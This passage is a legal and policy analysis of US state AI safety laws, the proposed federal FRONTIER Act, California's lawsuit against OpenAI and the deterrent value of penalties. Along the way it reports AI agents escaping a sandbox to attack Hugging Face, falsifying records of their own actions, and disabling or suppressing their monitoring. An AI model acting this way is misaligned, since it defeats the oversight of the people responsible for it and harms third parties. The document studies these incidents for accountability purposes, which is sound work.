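California and New York had both planned much higher penalties. Late amendments to California's SB 53 cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. New York's original figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the lower penalties into law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

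Agencies have a small role in enforcement. After a hearing, the Illinois emergency agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct a false one. The statement covers details such as owners, offices and contacts, so these fines have little to do with safety. New York's new office can make rules, which may matter more in the long run. It must also consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, and this is the clearest referral route in the three laws.

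The biggest change from the voluntary system is that developers must now comply with their own frameworks. In California, a developer that breaks its framework can now face a penalty, where before 2026 it faced embarrassment. But the developer still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but neither California nor New York requires it to use any.

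A standard that the developer wrote can be hard to enforce. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. The model had reached the high-risk threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. The group said that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

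The Midas Project could not ask a court to settle the question, because only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. The attorney general's department told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. If ambiguity protects a developer in cases like this, companies have a reason to write vaguer frameworks. New York's version of the law may help a little, since it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk.

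### What Illinois will learn from its audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 7, 2026. Its audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including the duty to follow its own framework. The Act does not require the auditor to judge whether that framework is good enough to keep the public safe.

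The auditor gets much better access than most invited evaluators. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor, and the state does not license or approve the auditor.

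The state receives only a redacted copy of the audit report, even on request. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Greenberg Traurig interprets this provision the same way in *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Under a separate provision, both authorities can access the report on request, but again "with redactions".

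The request may still be useful, because an official who suspected that a company had redacted too much could perhaps use it to get a fuller version. The copy the developer sends automatically can have "appropriate redactions", which is a vague phrase, while the copy it provides on request is subject to the redactions the Act specifically permits. These protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, or keep the developer within some other law. The developer makes the redactions in both cases, though it must describe and justify them as far as it safely can.

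The Illinois General Assembly evidently expected the state to obtain some unredacted reports, because it exempted them from public records requests. The attorney general could presumably demand an unredacted report during an investigation, since the developer must keep the full text while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. But the attorney general would need a reason to open an investigation, and the developer may have redacted the passage that would have provided it.

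An auditor who finds a serious departure from the framework must describe it, report the reason for it and include any recommendations. The auditor cannot fine the company or stop a release. The Act does not provide a way for the auditor to report directly to the attorney general, and the developer can impose confidentiality requirements. To punish the developer, the attorney general would have to notice the finding in the redacted report, decide to sue and prove the violation in court. A developer that refused the auditor access would also risk a lawsuit, because it would arguably lack the audit that the Act requires.

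### Designation without compulsion

California Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813, a law on independent verification organisations (IVOs), on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier version, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, required IVOs to demonstrate expertise and allowed them to check whether an AI system complied with state law or met an "advanced safety standard".

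A developer does not have to hire an IVO, open its records to one or act on what it finds. The bill originally offered some protection from lawsuits as an incentive to take part, but the legislature removed it. AB 1405, another California law of September 2026, began as a bill to make AI auditors enrol with the state and to let people report misconduct by them. Such rules can make auditors more trustworthy, but they give auditors no rights against developers.

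Official recognition of evaluators could still be useful. A hospital choosing between two AI systems might prefer the one that a designated evaluator has approved, and an insurer might charge less to insure it. A developer in Illinois could cite its auditor's California designation as evidence of the auditor's competence. The audits are voluntary, but a later law could make them compulsory without first having to create a system for approving auditors.

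### Why OpenAI did not have to report the July attack

California requires developers to tell the Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. An incident in which hundreds of AI agents attacked another company for about two and a half days would seem to qualify, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that it did not. SB 53 recognises four kinds of incident:

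- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

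OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody is known to have died or been hurt, and the damage appears to have been far below $1 billion. According to the same Assembly analysis that recorded the cut in penalties, late amendments had limited some reportable incidents to those causing actual harm.

Deception is the only category that might have covered the attack. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to this category, and only if the evaluation was meant to bring out that kind of deception. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is too broad. Wijk and colleagues later found that some of the agents had falsified entries in records of their own actions, which looks like an attempt to deceive the developer, although the cases they found were small tests. The attorney general could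 therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the incident. OpenAI would probably answer that the falsified entries did not materially raise the chance of a catastrophe, and a court might well agree.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost the same way, so if a similar attack happened in 2027, the developer might not have to report it under any of the three laws. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would then make no difference.

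An evaluator that discovers an incident can report it as a member of the public. The states must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. The EU's scientific panel, by contrast, can expect a decision on its alerts within two weeks. SB 53 also protects employees who take certain safety concerns to the attorney general, but only those responsible for handling critical safety risks. An outside evaluator who broke a confidentiality agreement to report the same facts would need protection from some other source.

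### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI despite the gap in SB 53. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint's caption cites two general laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance provision, but not SB 53, which expressly preserves duties and remedies under other laws.

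The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. A developer's voluntary safety promise can therefore be used as evidence of deception. Nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. California courts have applied it to products such as lead paint, but its use against a company's AI model testing is new.

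The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every Californian who saw a misleading statement.

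The court order is probably the more important remedy, because a judge could set conditions on how OpenAI tests its models and punish the company for ignoring them. American judges sometimes appoint an outside monitor to check that a company obeys. If that happened here, an evaluator backed by the court would work at OpenAI under a state law that does not mention AI.

The investigation has already revealed more than voluntary disclosure did. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, Xinhua reported from the complaint, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The invited inquiry seems to have helped the state too, since the complaint gives the number of agents in the attack as about 700, the same figure that Wijk and colleagues published in August.

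Legal power did not get the state everything it wanted, however. The California Attorney General's office served a subpoena on September 30. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quoted an OpenAI spokesperson who said that the company had engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The lawsuit should give the state better tools, because each side can ask the judge to make the other hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

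OpenAI can reasonably argue that it has tightened its testing since July, which would weaken the case for a court order about future conduct, and that statements about taking safety seriously are too general to deceive anyone. But Boone notes that, according to the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That makes it harder to present the July failure as isolated. If this behaviour occurred in ordinary use rather than in a test, it might also fit SB 53's deception category better than the attack did.

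In his November 22 newsletter, Bonta repeated the claim that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The case is at an early stage, and no ruling had been reported by early December, so the allegations remain unproven.

Florida used general law in this way before California did. It sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, seven weeks before the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Laws like these are useful because they already exist and cover conduct that lawmakers did not anticipate in any AI statute, but a developer learns what they require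 of it only after a court decides, which can take years.

### Federal power, voluntary and otherwise

The federal government tests models mainly through CAISI, which is part of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not give the institute power to block a release or fine a company that stopped cooperating.

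President Trump's executive order of June 2026 did not change this. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it directs federal agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, to do more about AI risks. The firm considers the order consistent with the administration's preference for voluntary engagement and its wish to avoid "overly burdensome regulation". An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot impose a new duty on a private company unless a statute already allows it.

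The government's framework for reviewing new models is also voluntary, and it is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell what reviewers test for, how a model could fail the review or who would be told about a bad result. There may be good security reasons for keeping parts of it secret. But if a developer released a model after a worrying review, the public would have no standard for judging that decision.

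In June 2026 the government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, which cut off foreign users, as Kelly reported. Unlike earlier invitations to cooperate, the restriction was binding. The main statute on such exports, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Department of Commerce require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad. A company that ignores the requirement risks heavy civil penalties, and a wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

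Congress wrote export law to control which foreigners get American technology. It does not set a safety standard for models sold at home or entitle an evaluator to inspect them. Officials could in principle use it after an alarming test result, and they could do so within one department, since Commerce houses both CAISI and the bureau that administers export controls. But no law obliges them to respond, and they could just as easily restrict a model for trade or foreign policy reasons. Export control is a poor substitute for a binding check because a developer cannot reliably avoid the sanction by operating more safely.

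Such powers may nonetheless make voluntary requests more persuasive. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold new models back from British testers, both companies knew that the government had recently cut off one of them from its foreign customers. It is unclear whether this affected their response, but if it did, that would help explain why an American institute with no formal right of access has had less trouble getting models than its British counterpart.

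### Could Washington override the states?

Under the doctrine of pre-emption, federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding the three state acts.

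In December 2025, President Trump tried to take control of AI regulation from the states without Congress by signing an executive order. The order set up a group in the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the group would have to persuade a judge. Just over a week after the order, Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026).

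When Wilson Sonsini reviewed the Illinois law after its passage, there had been no federal challenge to the California or New York statutes. The firm thought the Illinois law might be more exposed because it requires annual audits. A company could probably object more easily to having to hire an outsider and publish that person's conclusions than to having to publish its own framework. If so, the audit requirement, which helps outside evaluators most, is also the provision most likely to end up in court. It will not take effect for another year.

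California can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits at least as strict as the Act's. A federal standard without such audits would leave the Illinois duties in place unless Congress expressly overrode them.

California's suit against OpenAI is less vulnerable to federal preemption, because it relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, which apply to every business. A federal law that overrides only AI-specific state rules might not affect such suits. A broader one could bar states from using any law to control how developers train and test their models, and OpenAI would then have a strong argument for dismissing at least part of the case.

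## How would a licensed evaluator's finding lead to a sanction?

A federal law could let evaluators report directly to the government, which the three state acts do not provide for. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) describes such a system in enough detail to trace a finding from the evaluator to court.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with two more members of each party on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced in any jurisdiction, but expected passing it to be "a pretty heavy lift".

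The official record in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees as of September 9. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for a committee session that month to amend the bill and add rules on containing models.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 4 Trahan had a revised version of the bill, which Obernolte had not formally joined. The bill now competes with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and a draft SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside the companies. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. The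 provisions below are from the July bill, and the revision may have changed some of them.

### An auditor for some, an IVO for others

The July bill uses the same computing threshold as the state laws. It defines a "large" developer as one that has had revenue above $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably qualify. Very large developers would also have to meet the duties of large developers, so they would need both an auditor and an IVO.

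| | Auditor of a large developer | IVO of a very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Government licence | None, though the auditor must have shown competence | The Department of Commerce licenses it |
| Who hires it | The developer | The developer |
| Main question | Has the developer substantially complied with its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the developer's practices good enough? |
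| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the authorities | The developer and the Commerce Department, at the same time |
| Limits on access | The developer can restrict copying and note-taking | Only reasonable security rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets |

The auditor's job closely follows the Illinois model. The IVO's job is much more ambitious, because it can fault a framework even if the developer has followed it perfectly. Sending the report to both sides at once stops a developer from keeping an alarming result to itself, though the bill doesn't prevent an IVO from showing its client a draft first.

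The IVO would assess whether a model meets "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it might pass if it is likely to bring $50 billion in benefits. The bill leaves open how to value lives, or what to do when the developer gets most of the benefits and the public bears most of the risk.

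In *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, King prefers this approach to writing detailed technical standards into law because it can adapt as models and best practices change. But IVOs could disagree about whether the same company passes. The licensing process would narrow the disagreement a little, since applicants for a license have to submit their benchmarks and methods to the government for approval.

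### What the IVO could demand

The investigators OpenAI invited in had to negotiate for evidence. An IVO, by contrast, could ask for any unredacted records, systems and staff "reasonably necessary" for its work, and the developer would have to provide them promptly. This right would also apply to models that the developer uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. A developer that refused could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

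A developer could dispute what is "reasonably necessary", and only a court could settle the dispute. An IVO with a report due would often have to submit it without the disputed access. The bill requires the IVO to describe any material limit on its access, much as Wijk and colleagues did voluntarily.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs and receive their reports. This official could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding, check whether a developer had made a correction, or look for new risks after a serious incident. The wording seems to allow the Under Secretary to use a different IVO, so the government could get a second opinion without the developer's permission.

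### The month after a bad report

Suppose an IVO finds that a developer's internal coding agents can switch off the system that monitors them. The IVO recommends confining the agents to a sealed environment until the developer fixes the problem. The table shows what would happen next if each side took all the time it was allowed.

| Day | What has to happen | What a failure could cost |
|---|---|---|
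| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer | The IVO's licence |
| 14 | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections | Up to $1 million a day for the developer |
| 21 | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate | The IVO's licence |
| 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary a report that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original findings | Up to $1 million a day for the developer |

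The deadlines are shorter when new information overturns an earlier report. The IVO then has seven days to send a supplemental report, the developer has seven days to reply, and the IVO has seven more to give its opinion. The Under Secretary must have both the developer's response and the IVO's opinion by day 21.

The developer redacts the public copy, but its decisions are no longer final. The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general can challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to review it, if necessary by reading the full report in private. The bill does not expressly let the Under Secretary restore redacted text, but a copy with excessive redactions would breach the duty to publish, and that breach carries the same daily penalty.

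Nobody had a right to challenge Anthropic's cuts to METR's November assessment. Even under the bill, IVOs, journalists and members of the public could not start such a challenge themselves. The reports held by the Under Secretary would also be exempt from public records requests.

### Can a developer ignore the correction?

Suppose the developer replies on day 14 that confining its agents would slow its research and it will change nothing. On day 21 the IVO calls the reply inadequate, and on day 30 the developer forwards the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary. The developer has met every deadline and probably broken no rule.

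Very large developers face penalties for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a reply or a report, refusing an extra assessment, failing to publish, and materially misleading the government in the day-30 report. None of these clauses requires a developer to carry out a correction. The attorney general can also seek an injunction, but only to make the developer comply with the section on IVOs. Because that section doesn't require corrections either, a judge would struggle to order one.

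A government lawyer could still argue that such a duty exists. One clause mentions "corrective action obligations under this section", and the day-14 reply must describe what the developer is doing "to implement" the IVO's recommendations, which arguably assumes that it will implement them. But the clause on revoking licences is evidence against this reading. It lets an IVO whose client turns out to be unsafe keep its licence by showing that it recommended adequate corrections and the developer failed to make them, so the drafters evidently expected some developers to refuse.

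A developer that openly refuses a correction is therefore safer from sanctions than one that promises to make it with no intention of doing so, because the false promise could count as a material misrepresentation. Refusing might also cause the developer little embarrassment, because the bill requires it to publish the IVO's original report, but not its own reply or the IVO's opinion of that reply.

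A developer that ignores a correction could still be punished if its conduct also breaks its own safety framework. Large and very large developers would have to comply with their frameworks, and a breach carries the same penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. If this developer had promised in its framework that agents could never disable their monitoring, the attorney general could sue over the breach and use the IVO's report as evidence. If it had promised only "appropriate monitoring", the case would face the same problem as the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

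The Under Secretary might be able to close part of the gap by regulation, because the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But this may mean corrections that an IVO has to make to its own work, since the phrase appears in a list of rules for overseeing IVOs and developers do not hold licences under the bill. Even if the rules could bind developers, the bill's list of penalties refers to particular subsections and does not mention breaches of these rules.

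A better route may be the separate power to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The Under Secretary could require every framework to include a promise to carry out an IVO's corrections, perhaps with a right of appeal. A developer that ignored a correction would then be breaking its own framework. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes frameworks as "conforming to" the minimum requirements, which suggests that the sponsors think the requirements would bind developers. But the section that creates the duty to have a framework does not mention the minimum requirements. A developer would also argue that Congress required companies to answer an IVO and could easily have required them to obey it.

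Without such a rule, the bill provides no sanction for a serious weakness unless it breaks a promise or amounts to an emergency. The European Commission can fine a developer for not carrying out a measure the Commission has requested, even when there is no emergency. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that lets the Under Secretary turn an IVO's recommendation into an order. A government official would then be responsible for the order and the developer could challenge it, which seems fairer than making a private firm's advice compulsory. The revised bill may not go this far either, since Hashim and colleagues say it has no binding federal safety standards.

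### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that concludes a model poses such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can act without a referral and does not have to act on one.

An order would normally begin as a provisional one lasting up to 45 days. The Secretary would first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The Secretary would then have 30 days to rule. If both sides used all their time, five days would remain to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

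A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., but the order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, American judges usually give officials considerable deference on technical matters. A developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court before a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds.

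Breaking an emergency order would bring far heavier sanctions than ignoring an IVO. A developer could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The attorney general could get an injunction without proving irreparable harm, which American courts usually require. Anyone who wilfully broke the order could be imprisoned for up to ten years and fined up to $1 million per violation. The order would also normally cover retrained versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by renaming the model.

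An emergency order is therefore the surest way to make an IVO's recommendation binding. The order must describe any correction that would remove the danger and state the conditions for lifting the restrictions. The Secretary could copy both from the IVO's report. In the example, the Secretary could forbid the developer to run its coding agents outside a sealed environment until the monitoring worked.

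Whether the Secretary could do so depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and it defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do. Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. Agents that can disable their monitoring might well qualify. A developer would answer that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless, and that Congress intended these powers for real emergencies. The literal reading would close most of the gap for ignored corrections, but it would also let one official halt a great deal of research.

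The same definition determines when an IVO must refer a case. An IVO that failed to do so could lose its licence for neglecting its duties, so a cautious one would probably refer any doubtful case. If every IVO did this, the Secretary might start to treat referrals as routine.

The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used export controls for that purpose, as they may have done with Anthropic's models in June, a developer could ask the court to stop them. Officials could still restrict exports for other reasons.

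### How an IVO gets and loses its licence

To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if, for example, the plan was misleading, the IVO lost its independence, or its methods became obsolete.

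An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction. This gives the IVO good reason to be frank with a paying client, but also to recommend every correction it can think of, since an extra recommendation takes little effort and may later save its licence. Developers would then find it easier to dismiss the important recommendations as defensive paperwork.

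Revocation is also the main sanction against a dishonest IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making misrepresentations, but its civil penalties apply only to developers. The bill also protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, unless the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

The whole system depends on an office that does not yet exist. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the July bill establishes the Under Secretary with a single line in its definitions and gives that official 180 days to write several sets of rules. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, so a delay would postpone everything else. Even if the Under Secretary issued that licence on the day the rules were due, developers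 would have about 18 months from the bill's passage to hire one.

The July bill would have blocked the California, New York and Illinois laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting without waiting for their federal replacements to take effect. AVERI, an institute that promotes the auditing of frontier AI, supported the bill but wanted those laws to stay in force until the replacements were ready. Trahan's revision goes further than AVERI asked and leaves stronger state laws in place. Even the July version would not have blocked California's suit against OpenAI, because it exempted laws that apply to every business.

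### Who has to act on a finding?

An IVO would decide what to examine, what it had found and what the developer ought to do about it, but it could not fine anyone or forbid anything. A fine would require the attorney general to sue and a judge to agree, and only the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order. None of these officials would have a deadline for responding to an adverse report, whereas the EU's AI Office has one for responding to alerts from its scientific panel.

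The IVO may refer any violation of the section on IVOs, such as a refusal of access, directly to the attorney general. A developer's breach of its safety framework, the violation most likely to matter, falls under a different section, so the referral power does not clearly cover it. The IVO could describe the breach in its report, but the Under Secretary or the attorney general would have to notice it there.

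An employee who saw the company quietly abandon a promised correction would have even fewer options. The July bill let anyone confidentially report a critical safety incident, which includes any loss of control over a model, even if no one is killed or injured. But an ignored correction is not an incident. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation, which is slightly too strong given that they could report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the sponsors' June draft had strong protections for whistleblowers and that the July bill dropped them all, so an employee who did report something could lose their job.

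The president can fire both the attorney general and the Secretary of Commerce. If the president wanted faster AI development, an IVO could send repeated damning reports without any consequence for the developer. State attorneys general are the bill's main protection against this. Those who opted in would receive reports and referrals and could sue for the same penalties and injunctions without federal permission, but they could not issue an emergency order.

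However, the US attorney general could join a state's case or bring a separate one over the same violations. A separate federal case would pause the state's case, which could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement might therefore end a tougher state case if a court approved the settlement as a binding judgment.

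## Are the penalties large enough to change a developer's choice?

Even if an official acts on an evaluator's finding and wins in court, the developer may decide that the violation was worth the penalty. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of this choice in *Crime and Punishment* (1974). He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from spending their time and money on something else. He meant the model to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as robbery.

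In its simplest form, breaking a rule does not pay when

p × f > g

Here p is the probability that an authority punishes the offender, f is the size of the punishment in money, and g is what the offender gains from the violation. If a company gains $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of paying a $40 million fine, it expects to pay $8 million, so the violation is still profitable. A $60 million fine would make it unprofitable. This version assumes the company cares only about the average outcome.

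The law sets the size of the penalty (f), while an evaluator mainly affects the probability of punishment (p). A developer is punished only if somebody discovers the violation and an authority then acts and wins. Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering that a developer skipped a safeguard it had promised, and half of such discoveries end in punishment, so p is 5%. If an evaluator with a right to read internal records raises the chance of discovery to 60%, p rises to 30%. The expected cost of a $1.2 billion fine then rises from $60 million to $360 million, but that of a $1 million fine rises only from $50,000 to $300,000. (All these numbers are invented.) A right of access therefore does little to deter a large developer if the penalty is tiny.

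*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same condition to India's data protection law, counting reputational loss as well as the fine. In its illustrative case, a company can save 100 million rupees a year by not complying, but risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. Compliance is cheaper if the chance of punishment is above about 3%, so the regulator's ability to catch violations matters more than the size of the fine. In American state laws on AI, the weakness is the size of the fine.

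### The price of refusing access

An invented developer with annual revenue of $40 billion is about to release a model. An evaluator has a legal right to test the model first, which would delay the release by 60 days and cost the developer $10 million a day. The developer refuses access for those 60 days and releases the model on schedule, which saves it $600 million. It estimates a 50% chance of being punished. The table applies real maximum penalties to this case.

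| Maximum penalty | Total over 60 days | Expected cost at 50% | Chance of punishment needed to deter refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million once (a first violation of the California, New York or Illinois law) | $1 million | $0.5 million | Even certain punishment is too cheap |
| $1 million a day (the FRONTIER Act, for denying an IVO access) | $60 million | $30 million | Even certain punishment is too cheap |
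| $10 million a day (the same bill, for breaking an emergency order) | $600 million | $300 million | Certain punishment only breaks even |
| 3% of worldwide annual revenue (the EU's AI Act) | $1.2 billion | $600 million | More than 50% |

The third row is included for scale, since refusing access would not by itself violate an emergency order. Of the three states, only Illinois gives an outside auditor a right of access.

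Even the expected European fine only equals what the developer would gain by refusing. If the developer put the chance of punishment at 40%, it would expect a net gain of $120 million from refusing. More generally, a 50% chance of a 3% fine deters only violations worth less than 1.5% of annual revenue, or about five and a half days' sales.

A developer that openly refuses access has already revealed the violation, so better detection would not help. The uncertainty is whether an authority will act and win. A developer with something worse to hide will also compare the penalty for refusing with the consequences of what the evaluator would find. The AI Act sets the same 3% limit on fines for refusing access and for the violation an evaluator might uncover, but a damaging finding could also lead to lawsuits and a recall, so refusing might still be cheaper.

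### Orders to stop a release

An order can prevent the gain that a fine only penalizes afterward. If an authority banned the release the day the developer refused and kept the ban until the evaluator had finished, the developer would face the 60-day delay anyway. It would gain nothing by refusing, so even an expected penalty of $0.5 million would leave it worse off.

Whether the penalties are large enough depends on how soon the order comes. If it came 15 days after the release, the developer would keep $150 million from early sales. A fine of $1.2 billion would then deter it if the chance of punishment were above 12.5%, but 15 daily penalties of $1 million would not deter it even if they were certain.

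The developer's choice also depends on how likely it thinks an order is. If it sees a 50% chance of an immediate order without a fine, it would still expect to gain $300 million by refusing, because the worst outcome is the delay it would have faced by cooperating. If the order came with a $1.2 billion fine, it would expect to lose $300 million. An order therefore deters refusal best when it comes with a fine.

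An order also needs its own penalty for noncompliance. A developer that ignored one would save $10 million a day, which equals the FRONTIER Act's maximum civil penalty for each day of a violation. The bill's prison terms for people who wilfully break an emergency order may matter more, because a company can't serve an executive's sentence the way it can pay their fine.

The main drawback of orders is that the harm from a mistaken one cannot be undone. An authority can refund a fine it should not have imposed, but it cannot give a developer back two months of sales or customers two months of using the model. A ban on sales also does not affect a model that the developer uses only internally. To remove the gain in that case, the authority would have to restrict internal use, and somebody would have to check that the developer complied.

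### Real developers are larger

The invented developer is about the size OpenAI was in the summer. OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, was above $40 billion in August, according to PYMNTS (*OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears*, 2026). Mills (*Scoop*, 2026) reported that its annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion by late September. Anthropic's actual revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Dina (*Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026), and its annualised revenue at the end of October was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

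At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes, and a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2.4 billion. Percentage fines grow with revenue, while a flat penalty that was already small becomes trivial.

Rapid growth can also weaken a percentage fine, because the AI Act bases the maximum fine on the preceding financial year's revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it was a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). At that earlier quarter's pace, 3% of annual revenue would be only about $165 million.

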